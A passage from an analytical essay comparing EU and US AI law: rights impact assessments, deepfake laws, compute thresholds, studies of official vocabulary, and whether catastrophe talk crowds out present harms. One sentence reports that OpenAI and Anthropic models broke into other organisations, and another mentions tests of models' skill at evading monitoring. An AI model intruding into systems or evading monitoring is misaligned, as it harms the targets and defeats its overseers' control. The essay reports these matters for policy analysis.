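The Commission's 2021 proposal put most duties on the companies that sell AI. In 2023, Parliament proposed that nearly every organisation using a high-risk system also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment. Negotiators kept this requirement in Article 27 but limited it mainly to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, lenders that score credit, and life and health insurers.

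Before first using a system, these organisations must describe how and how often they will use it, whom it will affect and what harm it could do. They must also set out who will oversee it and how people can complain, and notify the authorities. A welfare office, for example, would have to consider claimants who cannot use an online form. But Article 27 does not require an organisation to abandon a system if the assessment turns out badly.

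The Omnibus postponed this duty and made it easier to meet by letting organisations reuse parts of the assessment that data-protection law already requires. The delay does not cover police use of live facial recognition, because Article 5 already applies and makes a rights assessment a condition of that use.

Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems that people use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", including systems from private contractors. The legal reason is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Because of the word "exclusively", a drone camera that an army and a border force both use would still fall under the Act when border guards use it.

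The Commission proposed exempting only military uses, and national governments extended the exemption to national security. Rights groups objected that a government could avoid the rules by labeling ordinary surveillance "national security". Their concern is reasonable, since the term is much vaguer than "military" and the authorities who want to use a system often apply the label themselves.

### Federal laws on specific harms

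Congress has passed no general AI law, but it has criminalized publishing intimate images of an identifiable person, including AI fakes, without that person's consent. The Take It Down Act passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces that duty.

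The American and European laws address the same abuse at different points. The Take It Down Act punishes people who publish or threaten to publish an image and requires platforms to remove published images, while the EU ban makes companies liable for selling an unsafe image generator even before anyone posts a picture. The European approach should prevent more harm, but it requires officials to judge whether a company's safeguards were reasonable. The American approach is easier to enforce, though digital-rights groups warned that platforms rushing to comply would also remove lawful material.

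Agencies made other federal rules by applying older laws. In February 2024, after robocalls imitated President Biden's voice in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission decided that AI voices were "artificial" under a 1991 telephone law, so callers need consent to use them. Al-Maamari describes the same pattern in product safety, where the Food and Drug Administration regulates AI in medical devices and the highway safety agency deals with self-driving cars.

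How well older laws work depends on the officials who enforce them. Civil-rights laws also cover biased software, but in April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases about "disparate impact", in which a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages one group. Biased software usually discriminates this way, since few developers tell a program to reject women or Black applicants.

### One model under two thresholds

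If a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the EU threshold of 10^25, the EU presumes that the model carries systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks and, unless it persuades the Commission that the presumption is wrong, meet the extra duties for such models.

A model trained with 3 × 10^25 computing operations is below California's threshold of 10^26, so it isn't a frontier model under SB 53 and the company doesn't have to publish a safety report on it. No federal threshold is in force.

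A computing cluster just large enough to fall under Biden's reporting rule would train this model in about three and a half days. It would need about 12 days of training to reach California's threshold.

Both the EU and California also have rules that cover later changes to a model. In the EU, if another firm modifies a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations and uses more than a third of that computation, or 10^25 operations, the Commission's guidelines treat that firm as a provider with its own duties. California adds later training to the original total, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would pass the 10^26 threshold and become a frontier model after another 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning.

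Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, as Kaplan disclosed. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has since clarified that the totals include the later stages of training. Counting those stages, as California does, therefore does not bring the models back under SB 53.

Despite the disclosure, some leading models may still exceed the 10^26 threshold. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to the post that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to do so. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, whose models may be further above the threshold. But McCandlish himself warned that a threshold of 10^26 can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended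 a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, the same as the EU's.

Even the EU's threshold will not last if training keeps getting more efficient. Suppose that developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach the same ability. The figures for a model of constant ability would change as follows:

- **First year:** 1.2 × 10^26 operations, above both thresholds.
- **Second year:** 4 × 10^25, above the EU threshold only.
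- **Third year:** 1.3 × 10^25, still above the EU threshold.
- **Fourth year:** 4.4 × 10^24, below both.

The model would be just as dangerous in the fourth year as in the first, and more companies could afford to train it. The Commission could still designate a model below the threshold, but California's regulators have no power to do so.

According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan would rather combine independent evaluators inside the laboratories with tests of a finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitoring and the share of AI research it does. These measures are closer to the danger than compute is, but nobody knows the results until the company has built the model. A low compute threshold would therefore still work well as a first filter, with tests to decide which models need the strictest rules.

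### Why these risks and not others?

Legislators may have regulated some risks because they could measure them, but this does not explain every choice. It fits weapons and hacking, for which companies already had tests, and intimate deepfakes, which a court can usually recognise. But California law and the EU Code also cover loss of control, which had no established tests. Neither side limits energy use, although it is easy to measure and the AI Act requires developers to record a model's known or estimated consumption.

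Existing law helps explain which risks each side wrote into binding rules. The restrictions on biometric systems in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act build on data protection law, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a practice outside the bans may still be illegal under the EU's privacy law. Most American states had outlawed sharing real intimate images without consent before they passed laws on fake ones. Illinois has required companies to get consent for face scans since 2008, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under that law.

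Compute thresholds had no real precedent, since product-safety law does not rank goods by how much computation went into making them. Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination did not survive, even though it fit well with decades-old American civil-rights law.

Organised advocates also helped get some risks written into binding rules. Digital-rights groups pressed for the biometric bans, safety organisations for the rules on advanced models, and victims of fake images for the Take It Down Act. But EU officials classified AI in water supply and traffic control as high-risk because a failure could kill people, even though no comparable campaign had asked for rules on it.

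Some risks had organised advocates but still got no binding rule in the EU's AI Act. Trade unions are among the best-organised groups in Europe, but the Act has no rule on job loss. It only lets member states give workers stronger protection when employers use AI. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has opposed autonomous weapons since 2013, and the European Parliament called for a ban in 2018, but the Act excludes military AI.

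The omitted risks also arise when AI works well and sells well, as with job loss, concentration of power and much of the environmental harm. A company that replaces its call centre with reliable software has done what governments urged businesses to do, and a rule against the resulting job loss would have to limit the growth that the innovation framing promises. By contrast, the maker of a biased hiring program or a chatbot that helps a terrorist can fix the fault without giving up the product.

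Military use differs from the other risks because governments are the customers. They seem more willing to restrict other people's AI than their own. Article 5 of the EU AI Act makes exceptions for police, and Illinois's biometric consent law exempts state and local agencies. The United States justified its chip export controls partly by China's military use of AI, but left its own military use largely to Pentagon policy.

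Defenders of the AI Act can argue that pollution, monopolies and weapons belong in other laws. This argument is good for pollution and fair for monopolies, since competition authorities already have strong powers. It is weaker for weapons, because governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty.

Binding rules also only partly cover concentration of power, which can occur without any breach of competition law. Gstrein and colleagues cite a classification in which the centralisation of power among a few AI developers is itself a systemic risk. Supporters of all three framings have reason to worry about it, because a few companies could control dangerous systems, communities could lose any say over the technology, and European firms could depend on American suppliers. But they disagree about the remedy, and supporters of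 a European champion want at least one more large company.

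## Do the framings explain why the EU and the US differ?

Lawmakers in Brussels and Washington heard the same three accounts of AI's future, often from the same people. Sam Altman lobbied in both places, and a list of dangers that American companies accepted at the White House in July 2023 later appeared in a recital of the EU's AI Act. Yet the EU adopted a general AI law and Congress did not. If the framings explain that difference, officials in the two places must have given them different weight.

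Boine's *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* makes the boldest claim for the framings, calling stories "central drivers" of AI law because what officials believe AI to be determines what a law covers. For example, the officials who drafted the Commission's 2021 proposal pictured single-purpose products and wrote no rules for general-purpose models. But French officials had drafted such rules by May 2022, so that picture did not limit the EU for long.

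### What the official texts stress

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared the vocabulary of official AI texts from the EU, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025. They treated phrases such as "high risk" as single terms and recorded which terms appeared together within a sliding window of 15 words.

To separate meaningful pairs from coincidences, they used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). If P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and P(x,y) the share that contain both x and y, then:

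NPMI = log₂[P(x,y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂P(x,y)

The result is 1 if two terms always appear together, 0 if they do so as often as chance predicts, and negative if they do so less often. Guo and Zhang dropped weak pairs and treated the rest as links in a network, though they kept some links of essential terms such as "safety" based on raw counts.

Guo and Zhang then calculated two kinds of centrality. A term's degree centrality is the share of the other terms it is linked to. Its eigenvector centrality is high when the terms it is linked to are well connected, and they treat this second measure as a sign of where officials exercise power.

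| Measure | EU texts | US texts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | high risk 0.367; AI system 0.327; right 0.306; fundamental rights 0.306 | risk 0.388; AI 0.367; right 0.367; privacy 0.347 |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | conformity assessment 0.455; notified body 0.451; quality management 0.451 | education 0.437; employment 0.401; finance 0.401 |
| Closest to "safety" (NPMI) | health 0.517; security 0.319 | robustness 0.383; reliability 0.342 |

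Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, while the United States treats it as a system to optimise. In the EU, the check that a product meets requirements is called a conformity assessment, and an outside organisation that carries out such checks is called a notified body. In the Chinese texts, the word for safety and security is most closely associated with "stability", and Guo and Zhang conclude that China treats AI as infrastructure that the state must keep stable.

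"Right" has 18 links in the American texts and 15 in the EU texts, which complicates the usual contrast between a Europe that protects rights and an America that protects markets. The figures are consistent with networks of 50 terms, where a term can have at most 49 links, and "high risk" has 18 in the EU texts. The gap for "right" is partly a result of how Guo and Zhang divided the vocabulary, because the EU texts also contain "fundamental rights" as a separate term with 15 links.

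The choice of American documents probably matters more. Guo and Zhang name Biden's Executive Order 14110 as an example but give no full list. The most frequent American term in their counts is "automated system", with 209 uses, followed by "AI" with 151. Biden's order uses "AI" several hundred times, which suggests that the counts include little of it. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights uses "automated systems" constantly and lists health, employment, education, criminal justice and personal finance as sensitive domains. The same five fields have the highest eigenvector scores in the American network.

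The Blueprint dates from October 2022, before the study's period begins. Including it would not be unusual, since *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), which also compares the two systems, treats it as part of American risk policy. But if Guo and Zhang included it, the high score for "right" would come from a statement of principles with "Rights" in its title, and they would be comparing that statement with a binding European regulation.

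The American finding on safety is even weaker. "Robustness" appears in 15 windows, 14 of which also contain "safety". The window moves one word at a time and covers each word 15 times, so "robustness" occurs only once in the whole American corpus, as does "reliability". Two words near one mention of "safety" cannot establish that Americans see safety as an engineering property. The EU evidence is much firmer, since "health" shares 715 windows with "safety", but much of this overlap probably comes from the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights", which recurs throughout the AI Act.

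*Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility* (Nizza, 2025) made a similar comparison with different American documents, using four of Trump's 2025 orders alongside the AI Act and deliberately leaving out Biden's. The characteristic EU words were again "high-risk", "compliance" and "conformity", but the American ones were "policy", "national", "promote" and "leadership". *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analysed debates in four legislatures from 2014 to 2024 and found that members of the US Congress emphasised defence, while members of the European Parliament focused on ethical governance.

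American policy appears to be about rights, leadership or defence, depending on whether a researcher reads the Blueprint, Trump's orders or speeches in Congress. A fairer test would compare the AI Act with a similar American statute, such as Colorado's 2024 law, which regulated "high-risk" systems and required impact assessments. Its vocabulary would probably look much more European.

Guo and Zhang argue that the three powers regulate different things under the same words, so technical adjustments cannot align their rules. They call this "structural incommensurability". The argument is plausible for hiring software but fails for the most advanced models, because EU legislators, G7 officials and Californian legislators all wrote about weapons, hacking and loss of control, and partly borrowed one another's wording.

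Vocabulary also changes within the EU. In *Post-GPT Policy*, Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025) studied how the language of risk shifted around the release of ChatGPT and the drafting of the AI Act. They read 432 news articles and 374 policy-related documents from 2021 to 2023, according to Aalto University's *Corpora of AI discourse 2020-2024*. The recurring subjects were cybersecurity, the uneven distribution of computing power between regions, education about AI, and risks that occur at scale. Worry about computing power belongs to the innovation framing, and "at scale" is close to the Act's idea of systemic risk. Neither human dignity nor extinction stood out. Because the collection mixes journalism with policy papers, it is better evidence of public debate than of legislators' reasons.

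*Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) used software to sort EU policy texts by topic. It found that their focus moved from ethical aspirations to enforcement once the Act existed. The texts also contained less about the environment and the future of work, on which the Act has few binding rules.

### Rights, stability and habits of regulation

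In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, Mei and Sag (2025) dispute the European half of the usual contrast between the EU and the US. They are replying to the legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose *Digital Empires* (2023) describes a European model that puts fundamental rights first, an American one that favours markets and a Chinese one that favours state control. Mei and Sag argue that EU law is mainly a means of managing risk and keeping a union of formerly warring states stable, and that legislators use rights as instruments for that purpose. They support this with a history that starts at the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 and a comparison of EU and US law on privacy, cybersecurity, health care, labour and misinformation.

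Their reading fits the high-risk rules well, since most of those require companies to document and monitor their systems and give few new powers to the people affected. It fits the bans poorly, because a ban on inferring workers' emotions does very little for the EU's stability, and digital-rights groups had campaigned for it as a matter of dignity. Three and a half centuries of history also can't explain the change from the strict amendments of 2023 to the postponements of 2026, because the same history preceded both. Krarup and Horst pointed to a more immediate cause, the single market.

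Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, dispute the contrast for a different reason. They think the EU's own approach reflects the Californian belief that technology can solve social problems. Mei and Sag want critics of the American model to argue from results rather than from the word "rights", which is a fair demand, but they don't claim that the model is better.

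*A question of style* (Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein, 2026) attributes the difference to policy style, the habits with which governments make and apply rules. EU legislators try to foresee how AI's risks will develop and build one comprehensive system, which is hard to adapt later. American legislators act when a specific risk is clearly present, sector by sector or state by state. Harcourt and colleagues judge the American approach more stringent in practice because authorities can enforce it more easily. They also think states learn from one another's experience.

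American practice supports part of this account. Facebook paid heavily under Illinois's law on face scans, and New York's legislators rewrote the RAISE Act to resemble California's SB 53. But SB 53 deals with catastrophes that have not happened, an anticipatory style that Harcourt and colleagues associate with Europe. Colorado's legislators replaced their AI law before anyone had enforced it. The EU can also adapt quickly, as it did when legislators banned "nudification" apps within months of the Grok scandal. The EU's AI Office began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models only in August 2026, so it is too early to compare enforcement records.

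A policy style also needs explaining. An earlier conference paper by the same three scholars, *A Question of (Regulatory) Style*, suggested four possible causes: the economics of rival "digital empires", pressure groups, attitudes to risk and the structure of federalism.

### Institutions, companies and China

Institutions explain much of why only the EU has a general AI law. The Commission could propose a complete text in 2021, while American AI bills had to compete across several committees.

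The voting rules differ too. A law under the EU's ordinary procedure needs the support of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the population, and at least four governments must combine to block it. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half of the EU's people, but in November 2023 they were one government short of a blocking minority. In the US Senate, the filibuster lets a large minority stop most bills.

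However, voting rules determine whether a law passes and explain little about its content. The EU had the same institutions in 2021, when the Commission ignored general-purpose models, and in 2023, when negotiators wrote special duties for them.

Business interests explain some of the Act's content. The leading laboratories are mostly American, so the EU's strictest duties for models fell largely on foreign companies, and European politicians risked few jobs at home by supporting them. The best evidence is the French government's reversal, which came within months of Mistral's launch. Interests explain the rest of the Act less well, because the Commission also proposed duties for high-risk systems that apply to European hospitals, banks and manufacturers.

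Rivalry with China is a popular explanation in Washington. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples from both parties. In his farewell address, President Biden said "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing AI. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell also said she wanted to win. Altman asked the senators for sensible regulation "that does not slow us down".

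*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's 2023–24 hearings on AI oversight, also found that senators and industry witnesses spoke of a distinctly American way of regulating, with innovation as a core value, and contrasted it with China's.

Politicians in both parties talked about an AI race before and after January 2025, so this talk cannot explain why Biden and Trump adopted different policies. It explains the controls on chip exports much better. It is also an odd argument against regulation itself, because China has binding AI rules. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that those rules classify risk mainly by a system's capacity to shape political discourse, so they are no model for a democracy, but they do place duties on companies. European politicians also talk about an AI race, and they passed the AI Act.

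### Three closer comparisons

The EU and the United States have different legislatures, companies, legal traditions and publics. Three narrower comparisons hold more of these factors constant.

The main federal duty on AI developers ended in the week of Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, although the Constitution, the leading laboratories and China's position had not changed. *Bounding the Black Box* describes Executive Order 14179 as an explicit shift from reducing risk to promoting competitiveness, but wrongly says that the order revoked Biden's.

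The change in US policy under a new president is the best evidence that the views of the people in charge matter. The new administration kept voluntary tests for weapons and hacking risks but dropped instructions on algorithmic discrimination, which matches its beliefs more closely than any company's requests. But a new president also brings new donors, voters and staff, so comparing the two administrations cannot show whether the framing or the coalition behind it caused the change. Congress did not pass a general AI law under either president.

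The location of the laboratories does not decide policy, since California, where they are concentrated, passed binding rules on catastrophic risk while Congress had none. SB 53's drafters used the same arguments as the senators who failed to pass a licensing law, but California's Democrats control both the legislature and the governor's office, and most bills there need only a simple majority.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), written in March, recorded California Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and found that no other state's AI law addressed existential threats. Six months later, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. He had accepted the catastrophic-risk framing both times, but the second bill cost companies much less. The framing kept the subject on the agenda, and the companies' interests probably limited what legislators could do about it.

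ChatGPT's release in 2022 changed the EU's debate about AI, while the institutions handling the AI Act stayed the same. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) analysed 5,846 English-language news articles from the six months before and after the launch. Media attention to AI rose tenfold, and journalists linked AI more closely with dangers and quoted experts and political leaders more often. Suter and colleagues also found a steep rise in parliamentary debate, mostly about ethics and regulation.

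*How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from CAIS, a German research centre on digital society, summarises a study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer. They found that Parliament's narratives about AI hardly changed from 2020 to 2024. Its members believed throughout that lawmakers could govern AI and that Europe should do so together.

In *Contrasting AI Narratives in Parliaments*, Goldmann extended the comparison to the German Bundestag and hand-coded about 1,400 narratives from 43 documents. "Stories of control" were the most common in both parliaments. The next most common were stories of improvement in the European Parliament and stories of decline in the Bundestag. The findings are preliminary, and such coding can miss small changes in wording that have large legal effects, such as the addition of the term "systemic risk".

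Still, the result suggests that ChatGPT gave legislators a reason to act quickly on an existing belief that AI was governable. Uuk similarly says that ChatGPT made the gap in the proposal "politically impossible to ignore". Its release does not explain the choice of a compute threshold, which came from specialists. National debates do not clearly explain that choice either. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) examined opinion articles in Sweden and found that writers discussed short-term risks more after 2022 and long-term risks hardly at all. It concluded that the important developments were taking place at EU level.

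### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

If attention is scarce, one framing could weaken another by drawing attention away from it, even if the first never leads to a rule. Critics have made this charge against the catastrophic-risk framing since 2023, when a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial to dispute it.

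*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) is the fullest academic statement of the charge. Bareis, who had co-written the study of four governments' AI strategies, worked on this review with Ackerl and Heil at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). They searched two databases of peer-reviewed research and read 81 papers on existential risk from AI. They found bold claims that rested on weak foundations, including definitions of AI that depend on consciousness and calculations of the probability of disaster. Almost none of the papers discussed who owns the computing infrastructure.

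The KIT researchers argue that politicians and the public have limited attention, so attention to one future takes away from another future or a present problem. They cite von der Leyen's speech, Bengio's role in drafting the Code of Practice and California's SB 1047 as signs of influence. They conclude that these futures are "wishful worries", a historian's term for problems it would be nice to have.

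The review shows how academics write about catastrophe, but it does not measure how legislators spend their time. Its examples are also weak. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 (not August, as the review states), so the bill took nothing away from present-day protections. The review also credits Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen with moving existential risk to the centre of American policy, though Vance and Andreessen are among the best-known opponents of such warnings. The phrase "wishful worries" is already dated, because within six months of the review's publication OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations, which makes some loss of control a present harm.

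*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), which Uuk co-wrote, argues against critics who attribute three effects to talk of existential risk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives who favour self-regulation, and a public debate about the future instead of the present. The paper examines whether each effect exists and whether such talk caused it. It argues that executives are prominent because they already had money and power, and that companies in most industries prefer to regulate themselves. It adds that existential risks are a further reason for regulation now.

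The EU's duties for advanced models show that the last point is right. The reply is weaker on the question of attention, because a warning can be sincere and justify regulation but still use up a committee's time.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge on the public. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants:

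| Study | Date (2024) | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February | 3,000 in the US |
| 2 | 21 May | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK |
| 3 | 13 June | 4,800 in the US |

Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

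The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not reliably reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses. In the first study, they also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. In every group of the third study, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

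In the second study, however, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). The third study, which had more participants, found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Any distraction effect on individuals therefore seems to be small or absent.

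*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, citing the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes more cautiously told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

The experiments cannot show what happens in a legislature. A participant can rate two dangers highly without neglecting either, but a committee that spends a morning on bioweapons cannot spend it on welfare software. Participants read five headlines once, whereas a senator may work for a year with an adviser who has an interest in one subject. Legislators can also trade one protection for another, and a survey of individual opinions cannot capture that bargaining. To find out whether warnings about catastrophe displaced other concerns, researchers would have to compare hearing time, drafting staff and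 abandoned amendments before and after those warnings became prominent.

It is also doubtful that extinction warnings led to legislation by alarming the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that hearing about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health raises people's concern more.

The legislative record contains one plausible case of concern about loss of control displacing concern about discrimination. The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice removed discrimination from the list of named risks and kept loss of control, though they gave a legal reason for the removal. Elsewhere, policymakers took up both concerns together. In 2023, EU negotiators agreed on duties for advanced models, several new bans and the fundamental-rights assessment in one deal, and Biden covered both concerns in one order.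 Protections against discrimination were weakened most in Colorado's rewritten law and the Digital Omnibus, under pressure from people who wanted lighter rules for business.

Legislators' remedies can also fail to match their worries when nobody mentions extinction. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how members of 33 parliaments discuss AI and work, found that job displacement and insecure incomes made up 53.1% of what they said about threats. When they discussed regulation and restriction, the largest subject was copyright and the protection of creative industries, at 36.1%, while safeguards against displacement made up 27.2%. The smallest category, at 13.0%, covered algorithmic management, platform work and human oversight.
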